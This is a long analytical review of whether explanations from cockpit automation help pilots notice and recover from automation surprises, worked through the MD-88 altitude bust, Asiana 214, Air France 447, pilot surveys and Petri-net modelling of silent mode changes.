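# Explainable AI for pilots: do explanations help operators notice and recover from unexpected system behaviour?

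## What automation surprise is and what an explanation is supposed to change

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Airline pilots experience it because they spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot and a flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates speeds and altitudes along it. Explainable AI is research on making the output of automated systems understandable to people. In the cockpit, the idea is that a system should show the crew why it did something odd. Whether that helps depends on what goes wrong during a surprise, and an ordinary climb can illustrate most of it.

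### A climb through 5,000 feet

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes an event from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. An autopilot works in modes, settings that determine which quantity it controls and how. In the autopilot involved here, one mode makes the aircraft climb at a chosen vertical speed, another makes it climb at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed, and a third holds the present altitude. The pilot can separately arm an altitude capture, which limits how high the aircraft climbs. If no capture is armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

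The crew were level at 2,100 feet and had clearance to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the altitude capture, and began to climb at about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot, now close to its target, automatically changed to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into a climb, with no capture armed to stop it at 5,000 feet. The only sign that such an input could have this effect was a small window on the mode display, which had changed from "ALT" to blank.

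As the aircraft passed through its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, switched off the autothrottle and levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

His diagnosis was wrong. The capture had armed, but he had cancelled the level-off himself by turning the wheel. He still recovered, because altitude hold stops a climb whatever the cause.

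What misled him was his mental model, the working idea an operator has of how a system behaves and why. Rushby shows how to compare such a model with the real system. Let *I* be true when the pilot believes there is a ceiling on the climb, *A* when the capture is armed, and *L* when the levelling-off mode is active. Belief and system agree as long as

*I* = (*A* or *L*).

Arming the capture makes *I* and *A* true together. Near the target altitude, *A* becomes false and *L* becomes true, so the equation still holds. Then the pilot turns the wheel and *L* becomes false, but *I* stays true even though *A* and *L* are now both false. Rushby ran a program that tries every sequence of events the rules allow, and it found one that violates the equation. He wrote the rules to illustrate the method and does not guarantee that they match the real autopilot. Still, the exercise places the start of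 the mismatch at the turn of the wheel, nearly a thousand feet below the point where the captain noticed it.

### Noticing, diagnosing, acting, checking

To recover from a surprise, a pilot has to notice that something does not fit, work out what it is, act on it, and check that the action worked. Pilots often notice late. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and concluded that crews generally notice a problem not from the displays but when the aircraft does something strange, such as flying through a target altitude. By then there may not be enough time to recover. They considered the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do is weak.

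An explanation most obviously helps with the second step, diagnosis. It can help with noticing only if it appears unasked, since a captain who believes the capture is armed has no reason to look for an explanation. It helps with acting indirectly. The MD-88 captain did the right thing despite a wrong diagnosis, but he was lucky that the button he used worked for every cause. Still believing that diagnosis, he might well turn the wheel at the same moment on the next climb. For checking, he needs the current mode and a forecast of where the aircraft will level off. All of this takes time to read, and at 4,000 feet a minute the last thousand feet take fifteen seconds.

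Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can work, because some surprises come from inadequate mental models and others from inadequate information about the automation's present state. Training on the ground may correct a mental model, but the pilot must still find the current values in flight and read them correctly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found that many airline pilots could not explain such events. They list what a pilot has to understand about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does on reaching or missing that target. An explanation could reasonably cover the same four items, the last of which the captain was missing.

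### When the pilot is wrong and when the system is wrong

The climb was an expectation error because the system worked as designed and the pilot's expectation was wrong. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved a system error, in which the system, its data or its advice is wrong. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues attribute both crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, software that Boeing added so that the aircraft would handle like the previous 737. According to Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, a sensor fault activated MCAS, which pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilots from pulling up.

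Wen also offers a small piece of algebra that shows why the two cases are hard to tell apart from inside a cockpit. Write the machine's observation of some quantity as *x*<sub>A</sub> = *x*<sub>N</sub> + *f*<sub>S</sub>, where *x*<sub>N</sub> is the correct value and *f*<sub>S</sub> a sensor fault. Write the human's as *x*<sub>H</sub> = *x*<sub>N</sub> + *f*<sub>H</sub>, where *f*<sub>H</sub> is a human error. (The full version has further terms for cyberattack and sabotage.) The mismatch between them is then

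*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>H</sub> = *f*<sub>S</sub> − *f*<sub>H</sub>.

The mismatch does not depend on the correct value, so a pilot who sees only the mismatch cannot tell which side is at fault. An explanation based on *x*<sub>A</sub> alone cannot show which it is either.

In principle, a true explanation is enough to correct an expectation error, because it replaces the wrong belief with the right one. For a system error, the explanation has to expose a fault that the system may be unable to detect. Suppose MCAS had displayed a message that it was lowering the nose because of a sensor reading. The message would have been faithful, meaning that it reported what actually produced the output, but the reading would still have been false. Identifying the sensor and showing its value next to the value from another one could have helped. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive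 Information Systems* (2025) lists helping people to spot incorrect AI recommendations as one purpose of explanations. This works only if the explanation contains some sign of the error that the reader can recognise.

### What an interface can show

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows a system's state, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty, and explanations are one way to provide it. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) identifies two main schemes for describing transparency. The more relevant one here is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed for people who work with robots and software agents. Level 1 shows the system's current state, goal and plan, level 2 shows the reasoning and constraints behind them, and level 3 shows the projected outcome. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*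 (2020) also includes the chance of failure and the uncertainty of the prediction in level 3, so a confidence figure belongs at that level.

In the MD-88, a display of the aircraft's state would have read "climbing at 4,000 feet a minute, no altitude limit". A display of the reason would have shown that the wheel moved during the level-off, and a forecast would have shown the aircraft passing through 5,000 feet within seconds. But people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The captain wanted to know why the aircraft was climbing instead of levelling off, and a list of reasons for climbing would not have answered him. A contrastive explanation would have, provided the designer or the software correctly predicted what he expected. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that most work in the field relies on researchers' own intuition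 about what makes a good explanation.

An autopilot of this kind follows written rules, so its reasons are there to be looked up. A model that has learned from data offers no such list. Researchers therefore compute weights, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, or heat maps, which mark the influential parts of an image. Mehmeti (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, plans other methods for a neural network that proposes changes of speed and direction:

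- reward decomposition, which splits the score of an action into the separate goals behind it;
- policy visualisation, a picture of what the model chooses in which situation;
- counterfactuals, which show what would have had to be different for another choice.

These additions are only planned, and there are no results from controllers yet. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish between a model's explainability, the explanations people derive from it, and the interface that fits those explanations to a task. Something an engineer can use to debug a model may be no use to a pilot in a climb, so a good result for the model does not by itself carry over to the cockpit.

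Explanations also differ from alerts and recommendations. The voice warning that sounded as the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet was an alert because it drew attention to a deviation without giving a cause. "Press altitude hold" would have been a recommendation. Not everyone separates them this way. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) counts a warning alert as the lowest level of transparency, and Kong and colleagues group warnings with hazard explanations as "soft protection", meaning help that a human can override. The distinction matters for testing whether explanations work, because a cockpit assistant can deliver an alert, a reason and an instruction in one message. If crews then recover faster, the alert alone may be responsible, so isolating the explanation's effect requires a comparison with the same message minus the reason.

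### Two models of surprise and a survey of pilots

Researchers disagree about how pilots come to be surprised, and the disagreement affects what an explanation should do. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey trace the problem to the individual pilot, who trusts the automation too much and so checks it less. Uneventful flights reinforce the habit, and the pilot becomes less aware of the situation. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) starts from the situation instead, using 48 cases of surprise collected in interviews with 20 pilots. On this account, people read their instruments through a frame, a provisional story of what is going on, and tend to rationalise anomalies to fit it. They are surprised when an observation no longer fits, and then have to elaborate the frame or find another, often while handling several other tasks.

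*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compared the two models using a questionnaire returned by 200 airline pilots, most of them recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. Each pilot described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?". The individual model predicts that a surprise will sharply reduce trust, that an alarm or a colleague will usually reveal it, and that over-trust and poor awareness will be its causes. The sensemaking model predicts that trust need not fall much, that the pilot will discover the surprise, and that the main cause will be a lack of knowledge about the automation.

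Of the 180 pilots who reported an event, 59 per cent said their trust had not changed, and only 9 per cent reported a reduction above the midpoint of the scale. When asked who or what had discovered the problem, 89 per cent named themselves, 7 per cent an alerting system and 5 per cent the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits better on all three points.

The first result is reasonable support, within the limits of self-report. The second is weaker than it looks, because asking people about the last time they exclaimed "What is it doing now?" selects for events they noticed themselves and misses surprises that never came to light. De Boer and Dekker also mention that memory and self-esteem may have affected the answers.

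The third result depends on an interpretation. Pilots most often named "system malfunction" as the cause, in 63 per cent of events. De Boer and Dekker read this mostly as a faulty mental model, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. They are probably right about many of the cases, and Mauro and colleagues also observe that flight management systems rarely malfunction, although pilots complain about them. But the survey did not examine the individual events, and the pilots themselves described these as system errors. The paper's percentages also have different bases. Those for over-trust (12 per cent, 38 cases) and poor awareness (8 per cent, 25 cases) are shares of the 315 reasons given, while the 63 per cent can only be a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, over-trust comes to 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots named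 over-trust slightly more often. When they rated causes in general, though, they put lack of knowledge slightly ahead, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

So I would not treat the dispute as closed.

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts use the same survey answers to estimate that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

If the individual model is right, the main difficulty is getting the pilot to look at the explanation. A fluent explanation may also deepen the over-trust that caused the trouble. Explanations can help more under the sensemaking model, because a pilot searching for a new frame needs a reason and a contrast. Rankin and colleagues add that people rely mainly on local links of cause and effect, not on a complete model of the system, so one accurate sentence might be enough. The danger under this model is fixation, because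 a pilot may fit an ambiguous message into a wrong interpretation and hold on to that interpretation longer.

### What would count as evidence

A test of explanations has to measure detection, diagnosis and recovery. Detection time runs from the start of the mismatch, here the turn of the wheel, to the first sign that the pilot has noticed, and the results must include pilots who never notice. Researchers have to check the pilot's diagnosis against the actual cause, because an answer like "it didn't arm" can sound like understanding without identifying the cause. The recovery rate is the share of crews who return the aircraft to a safe state before it crosses some limit.

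An explanation is also supposed to change how pilots behave when the system is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes incidents in which users failed to recognise or correct an AI system's error. The tendency behind this is automation bias, which means accepting automated output without checking it against other evidence. An experiment can detect over-reliance, or following the system when it is wrong, only if it includes trials in which the system is wrong. It also needs trials in which the system is right, because otherwise a display that makes pilots reject everything will look like a success.

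The event should also surprise the pilots. Rankin and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots responded quickly to abnormal events presented as they had been in training, but failed to recall the response when similar events came in a different context. A simulator session in which pilots expect the fault is a poor test of whether they would notice an unexpected one.

Many studies also collect ratings. DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, reviewed five experiments that varied the level of transparency, with measures ranging from performance and response time to workload, trust and usability. Chen and colleagues report that operators performed better with more transparent agents and also found them more trustworthy. But higher trust is dangerous when the agent is wrong, and a trust rating doesn't distinguish that case from one where the agent is right. Ratings also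 can't replace measures of behaviour. A pilot can find an explanation clear, trustworthy and satisfying and still not notice the climb until 5,000 feet, and De Boer and Dekker note that nobody has yet established a strong link between high self-reported trust in automation and poor monitoring of it.

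## Asiana 214 and Air France 447: what an explanation could have told the crew

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The Asiana crash was an expectation error, while the Air France crash began with a system error, a set of false airspeed readings. Neither cockpit had a system that could explain its own behaviour. Anyone who proposes a message for these crews is therefore writing with hindsight, already knowing which fact mattered.

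### How the 777 stopped controlling its speed

An autothrottle moves the thrust levers to keep a chosen speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, traces the loss of speed control to an attempt to descend faster. The crew were well above the normal approach path five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying selected "flight level change speed", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. They had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.

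He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it stays switched on but does not control airspeed. Neither the pilots nor the observer noticed. This was a silent mode change, one the crew did not command and the cockpit signals weakly or not at all. The name "HOLD" is also easy to misread as meaning that the autothrottle is holding the speed.

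The NTSB's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), attributes the pilot's mistake to a faulty mental model. The model came from his simulator training, according to an account of the board meeting published by Informa Markets. Instructors had shown him that a disconnected autothrottle "wakes up" and adds thrust when the speed gets too low, but one that is still connected and in HOLD does not. Even his ground instructor had not known about this exception, and the pilot told investigators he was "astonished".

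The crew also came close to undoing the error by accident. The 777 has two flight directors, which show each pilot how to steer. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors makes the autothrottle control speed again. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides show that the pilots switched off each one during the approach but never had both off at once.

### The last 34 seconds of Asiana 214

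The times in seconds come from press reports of NTSB briefings and presentations, and they differ slightly from one another. According to early figures in Flying's *Asiana 214 Crash*, the aircraft was 34 seconds from impact when it passed 500 feet. The airspeed had just reached 137 knots, the correct approach speed, and the guidance lights beside the runway would have shown the aircraft slightly high. But the thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. At this point a display of the current speed would have reassured the crew, while a forecast would have shown that the speed would fall below 137 knots.

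The low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the crew advanced the thrust levers about 7 seconds before impact, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade press article. The four-second gap matches the NTSB animation described by the Los Angeles Times (2014). In the animation, the speed was already 15 knots too low before the alarm. The pilot monitoring called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added full thrust, but the aircraft could no longer climb away.

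The alert was late because its designers had intended it to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has height to spare. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach might also need to account for altitude and engine response time. Asiana had similarly complained in its submission to the investigation that the alert left too little time to recover during an approach (AIN, 2014).

A true and useful message would have been:

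*Autothrottle in HOLD since you closed the thrust levers: it will not keep 137 knots.*

The second half corrects the belief that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed on its own. The first half gives the reason, which might help the pilot avoid the mistake on another approach but is probably less urgent on this one. According to KQED, Asiana asked for an audible warning whenever the autothrottle stops maintaining speed, which would have been close to the second half alone, an alert without an explanation.

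The latest moment at which an explanation could have helped depends on when the engines needed power. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said that a properly re-engaged autothrottle would have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*. Moore, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, reports that investigators said acting nine seconds sooner could have been enough. He dates the crew's attempt to add power to 11 seconds before impact, which also gives 20 seconds. If the crew moved the levers at 7 seconds, as AIN reports, power was needed 16 seconds before impact.

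If the pilots needed ten seconds to notice the message, read it, decide and act, it had to appear at least 26 to 30 seconds before impact, which is 4 to 8 seconds after the aircraft passed 500 feet. The speed was still correct at 500 feet, so a message triggered by low speed would probably have come too late. A message triggered by the change to HOLD could have appeared earlier, because that change happened at a higher altitude.

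Pilots would learn to ignore the message if it appeared every time the autothrottle went into HOLD. Informa Markets points out that crews can use flight level change several times in a flight. The designer would have to restrict the message to cases such as a low approach with the engines at idle, and would then face some of the same difficulties as the designer of a better alert.

The crew were also slow to respond once they noticed the problem. The NTSB found that they became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. At the average rate of descent over the last 34 seconds, the aircraft would take about seven seconds to descend 100 feet. An explanation of HOLD might have prepared the crew to act sooner, but they would still have had to decide to abandon the landing.

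### Air France 447 loses its airspeed

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, which supply three separate computers. The French investigation bureau BEA concluded in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The times below are the BEA's, in hours, minutes and seconds UTC.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The speed on the left display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The captain was out of the cockpit on his rest break, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.

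The flight computers compare the three speeds and discard one that strays too far from the others. If the remaining two disagree, or if the accepted speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers change the control law, the rule that translates stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. The A330's normal law prevents a stall by limiting this angle, even when the pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers now changed to "alternate" law, which drops this protection and leaves only a stall warning.

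The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At 02:10:16 his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law, so the crew had the outline of a correct diagnosis after eleven seconds. A message such as "Airspeeds disagree, autopilot and stall protection off" could have given it to them at most eleven seconds sooner.

The crew of flight 447 failed to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure, which tells pilots to set known values of pitch and thrust until they can identify the faulty speeds. The BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed and found no sign in the crews' accounts that anyone had carried out the procedure's memorised steps, but those aircraft stayed within safe limits. In a BEA simulation of flight 447 without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly,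 which suggests that doing very little would have been safer than what he did.

### The bars that came back and the warning that stopped

The flight directors then gave the crew a reason to keep climbing. On the A330, each one displays two crossed bars that show the pilot how to steer. The bars disappear when the computers reject two of the three sources of air data. They return automatically when two speeds agree again, unless the crew have switched the flight directors off, which this crew had not done.

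The flight director bars disappeared at 02:10:08 and returned for a few seconds at 02:10:17. They reappeared from 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 with a target of 1,400. The system had probably adopted the aircraft's climb rate at the moment the mode engaged, so the bars may have guided the pilot to continue a climb he had caused by mistake. AIN's article on the report, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), puts this more strongly than the evidence allows. The flight recorder did not store the bars' commands, so investigators had to reconstruct them and could only compare the result with the pilot's actions.

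The stall warning began to sound continuously at 02:10:51. For the next 49 seconds, it sounded while the flight director bars were set for a climb. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The captain returned at about 02:11:42, and within seconds the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was now above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

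The stall warning stopped because the software treats the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which disables the warning. The designers wanted to prevent false warnings from sensors with too little air flowing past them. In this stall, the rule reversed the meaning of the warning. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down at about 02:12:17, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. To a pilot who didn't know the rule, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem.

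AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to the stall warning. A useful explanation at 02:11:45 would have been "Stall warning off because measured speed is below 60 knots; aircraft still stalled." The first part comes directly from the software's rule, but establishing that the aircraft was still stalled needs other evidence.

### Explanations that share the system's faulty inputs

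Like the MCAS message imagined earlier, an explanation on flight 447 could have passed on a false measurement. Before the long alarm, the stall warning sounded twice, briefly, at 02:10:10 and 02:10:13. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The iced probes probably made all three Mach values far too low, which raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and cut the warning short. The BEA calculates that it should have continued for about two more seconds and then sounded again. If the crew had asked why it stopped, software using the same data could have answered, "Angle of attack is below the warning limit." That answer would have described the computation accurately but given the crew false reassurance about the aircraft.

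The returning bars are a similar case. "Two airspeeds agree again" would have been a faithful explanation at 02:10:26, but it would have made the climb target look trustworthy. According to the BEA, the left speed remained wrong until 02:10:36 and the standby speed for about half a minute longer, so at least one of any two speeds that agreed at 02:10:26 must have been wrong. In its study of other flights, the BEA warns that two speeds can agree while both are erroneous and low.

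The display also had an arrow beside the speed scale that predicted the speed ten seconds ahead from recent measurements. When the copilot's probe thawed, the measured speed jumped, and the arrow on his side could have shown a significant acceleration around the time the stall warning began, even though the aircraft was losing speed. Pilots regard overspeed as a serious danger, so an assistant that reported the arrow as "speed is increasing" could have given the pilot flying another reason to keep the nose up.

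Checking one displayed value against another would not necessarily reveal the fault. The BEA gives an example of an A330 at 35,000 feet with a true airspeed of 461 knots and a headwind of 30. Its speed over the ground is

461 − 30 = 431 knots.

A blocked probe then reduces the calculated airspeed to 182 knots. The aircraft works out the wind by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, so the display now shows a tailwind of

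431 − 182 = 249 knots.

The ground speed is still correct because it comes from inertial sensors, which measure motion without using the Pitot probes. Airspeed and wind still add up to it because an opposite error in the wind value cancels the airspeed error. But no wind changes by 279 knots in a few seconds, and software that stored the earlier value could flag the change.

Independent data of this kind could also have supported the sentence "aircraft still stalled". The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots, a descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots) and a nose attitude of 16.2 degrees up. The aircraft was therefore descending at an angle of about 45 degrees, and its angle of attack, ignoring wind, was about 61 degrees. An explanation could have read: "Nose 16 degrees up, flight path 45 degrees down: stalled." It needs no airspeed data, but its designers would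 have to show that it didn't produce false alarms in other conditions.

### A time budget for the two crews

The table assumes that a crew takes three seconds to notice a message, three to read it, three to decide and one to act, or ten seconds in total. For comparison, the Asiana crew moved the thrust levers four seconds after the alert, and the Air France crew took eleven seconds to say that they had lost the speeds.

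| | Asiana 214: autothrottle in HOLD | Air France 447: airspeeds lost | Air France 447: stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 feet, 34 s before impact | 02:10:05, autopilot disconnects | 02:10:51, continuous warning |
| End | Power needed, 16 to 20 s before impact | 02:10:51, continuous stall warning | 02:10:57, severe buffeting probably reached |
| Seconds available | 14 to 18 | 46 | 6 |
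| Notice, read, decide, act (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Seconds left | 4 to 8 | 36 | −4 |

The time available to the crew depends heavily on the endpoints chosen. Buffeting, the shaking that airflow causes near a stall, does not mark the last chance to recover. If the third window runs until the warning stopped, the crew had 54 seconds, with 44 left after the message. The BEA's simulation cannot show how many of those seconds were still useful. It ends at 02:10:54 because no flight tests covered what the aircraft did next.

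The Asiana figures depend more on the assumed response time. If the crew had needed twenty seconds instead of ten, a message at 500 feet would have come two to six seconds too late. They might well have needed longer than ten, since the pilot monitoring was probably waiting for the speed at which he could extend the flaps when he missed the mode change. With a twenty-second response, the first Air France window would still leave 26 seconds, but that crew had several other messages to deal with, and the pilot monitoring read them out in no clear order.

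Crews would not reliably notice an explanation just because it was audible. The BEA cites studies in which people under heavy workload disregarded rare alarms that conflicted with what they could see. Crews in 17 comparable events noticed the stall warning, but many tended to think it inconsistent with the situation. An explanation might have helped most by countering that disbelief with the reason for the warning, such as "Angle of attack is above the stall limit; the nose-up input is increasing it." The angle-of-attack sensors were still giving valid readings at 02:10:51. However, the message would have had to arrive several seconds before the stall warning to be useful before the severe buffeting.

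## Messages that explain the autopilot's mode changes

The messages imagined for the Asiana and Air France crews relied on hindsight. A real aid has to generate its message in flight from the information in the autopilot's software at that moment. This is feasible for a silent mode change, because the software tests a condition before it changes the mode and could display that condition. Whether the message is worth adding depends on how often pilots fail to work out the reason for a change themselves.

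### How well airline pilots explain odd behaviour

Mauro and colleagues gave each of 202 airline pilots written accounts of three events, from a set of five, in which a properly working autopilot had surprised its crew. They asked the pilots what could have caused each event. They chose the events partly by drawing on incident reports that Trippe and Mauro (2015) had analysed in *Understanding Automation Surprise*.

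| Event | What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | Flew through the beam and tried to rejoin it from the other side | The turn was too sharp for the autopilot's limited bank angle | 83% |
| New, lower altitude assigned during the level-off | Kept climbing | In its capture mode, the autopilot does not respond to a new altitude | 49% |
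| Turning away from a hill just after take-off | Flew straight ahead | The autopilot keeps to the runway track up to a set height | 48% |
| Change of runway during the approach | Stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Descent with altitude limits along the route | Missed the limits | The computer's descent calculation, hidden from the crew, depends on position, altitude and speed | 21% |

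Mauro and colleagues scored an explanation as "complete" if it traced cause and effect from the stated conditions to the aircraft's behaviour, and as "correct" if it named an accurate cause but left out the mechanism. They counted both as acceptable, and counted implausible causes, suggested fixes without a reason and blank answers as unacceptable. The percentages come from 178 usable questionnaires. The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots (19 of 89 for the descent and 86 of 178 for the turn after take-off).

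Pilots' rank, years of flying and flight hours did not predict their performance. Captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and first officers 2,418. The captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than the first officers did, but they explained the events no better.

The questionnaire was easier than a real flight in one respect, since the pilots had no aircraft to fly and already knew that something odd had happened. But they also had no displays to consult, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. The two worst results both involve data that the flight management computer does not display, so a message could add the most in those cases. For example, "No route to the new approach: holding present heading" would have answered the runway question.

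Pilots may not try to diagnose a problem in flight. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) watched pilots handle disturbances to their flight path in a simulator. The pilots rarely diagnosed the cause, because they lacked the knowledge or the time, and poor feedback delayed detection. But they generally completed the scenario successfully, so pilots can sometimes recover without a diagnosis, and an explanation that improves diagnosis may not improve the outcome.

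### Finding mismatches before the flight

Designers need to know which silent mode changes are likely to mislead a pilot before they can build software that explains them. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) search for these changes with Petri nets in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*. A Petri net is a diagram in which transitions connect places that can hold tokens. A transition can move tokens on only if the places leading into it hold enough of them.

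One token marks the autopilot's actual state. Another marks the state the pilot should believe it to be in, given the commands the pilot has issued and the announcements the pilot has noticed. Suppose both tokens are in state S1. If the pilot commands a change to S2, both tokens move. If the autopilot changes to S2 by itself and the pilot does not notice, only the autopilot's token moves. The pilot's command needs both tokens in S1, so it can no longer fire, and software can find this deadlock automatically. (The deadlock belongs to the diagram. The button in the cockpit may still work.)

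Pizziol and colleagues' method has an advantage over Rushby's, which found the flaw in the MD-88 climb, because it doesn't require anyone to write down the pilot's mistaken mental model. Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and can go wrong only by missing an update. That assumption looks doubtful because about half the pilots in the survey could not reliably explain the altitude capture. If a pilot sees the mode change but draws the wrong conclusion from it, the error will not show up as a deadlock. Pizziol and colleagues accept that their method may not find every conflict.

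### Three conflicts in a motion simulator

To test the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot with rules borrowed from real ones:

- If the speed comes within 5 knots of the maximum while the aircraft is level or descending, the autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet a minute to prevent an overspeed.
- If the aircraft exceeds the maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects. The overspeed alarm then suppresses the disconnection alarm.
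- If the target altitude and the vertical speed contradict each other, the autopilot levels off.

The researchers built the three automatic changes flagged by the analysis into a fifteen-minute flight for ten general aviation pilots, who fly mostly light aircraft. The pilots knew they would face abnormal situations. They had recited the autopilot's rules at least twice, and during an hour of training they had practised recovering from the same three situations.

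| | Climb towards traffic | Autopilot disconnection | Halted descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Level off at once | Climb to 11,000 feet | Descend to 5,000 feet |
| What the aircraft did | Climbed at 1,000 feet a minute | Kept climbing with the autopilot off | Levelled off |
| Pilots who faced the conflict | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Pilots who detected it | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Pilots who solved it | 1 | 7 | 1 |

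In the climb towards traffic, the controller ordered the level-off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The display showed the unexpected climb rate in red, but seven of the nine pilots did not detect the conflict, according to the table of results. (The number is eight in the paper's text, which is how many failed to solve it.) All eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude error, because they had been busy entering the controller's instructions. The remaining pilot had foreseen the problem and reduced speed, so the autopilot never started the climb.

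All the pilots noticed the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter approach 11,000 feet. They could correct it by pressing the autopilot button, but half of them took 18 seconds or more to make a relevant move. Two others made one within ten seconds but still strayed more than 500 feet from their altitude.

During the halted descent, most pilots noticed that something was wrong but could not say what. Only one reported that he had understood the autopilot. The others said it had failed, although it had worked as designed and they had just been trained on its rules. This supports the disputed reading of "system malfunction" in *Models of Automation Surprise*.

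The success rates for the three conflicts differ by more than chance would readily explain (Cochran's *Q* = 6.4, *p* < 0.05). But the experiment cannot show why, because every pilot met the conflicts in the same order and the workload differed between conflicts. Its results are also a weak basis for estimating how often airline crews would fail, because it tested ten general aviation pilots on an invented autopilot.

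The results suggest that the conflicts call for different remedies. In the climb towards traffic, pilots needed something to catch their attention, and they might well have missed a silent line of text. They would also have had little time to respond to it, because Pizziol and colleagues counted the conflict as unsolved once the aircraft was more than 100 feet too high, which takes six seconds at a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute. For the disconnection, letting the suppressed alarm sound might have been enough. An explanation could have helped most in the halted descent, where pilots noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it.

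### The halted descent, step by step

Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying an explanation and consider it particularly relevant to the halted descent. The conflict develops as follows:

1. The aircraft is descending through 9,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, with 5,000 feet as its target. Pilot and autopilot agree about this.
2. The controller asks for 325 knots, which is 5 knots below the maximum, and the pilot sets that speed.
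3. When the aircraft reaches 325 knots, the overspeed rule replaces the descent with a climb of 1,000 feet a minute.
4. A climb cannot reach a target below the aircraft, so the rule for contradictory settings makes the autopilot level off.
5. The pilot still expects a descent.

The proposed message is "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Software could generate it from the two rules that fired. It would be faithful, but its second half might confuse the pilot, whose own settings were perfectly consistent: a descent to a lower altitude. The contradiction arose only when the autopilot substituted a climb. A message built around the pilot's expectation might read:

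*Descent stopped: speed within 5 knots of maximum.*
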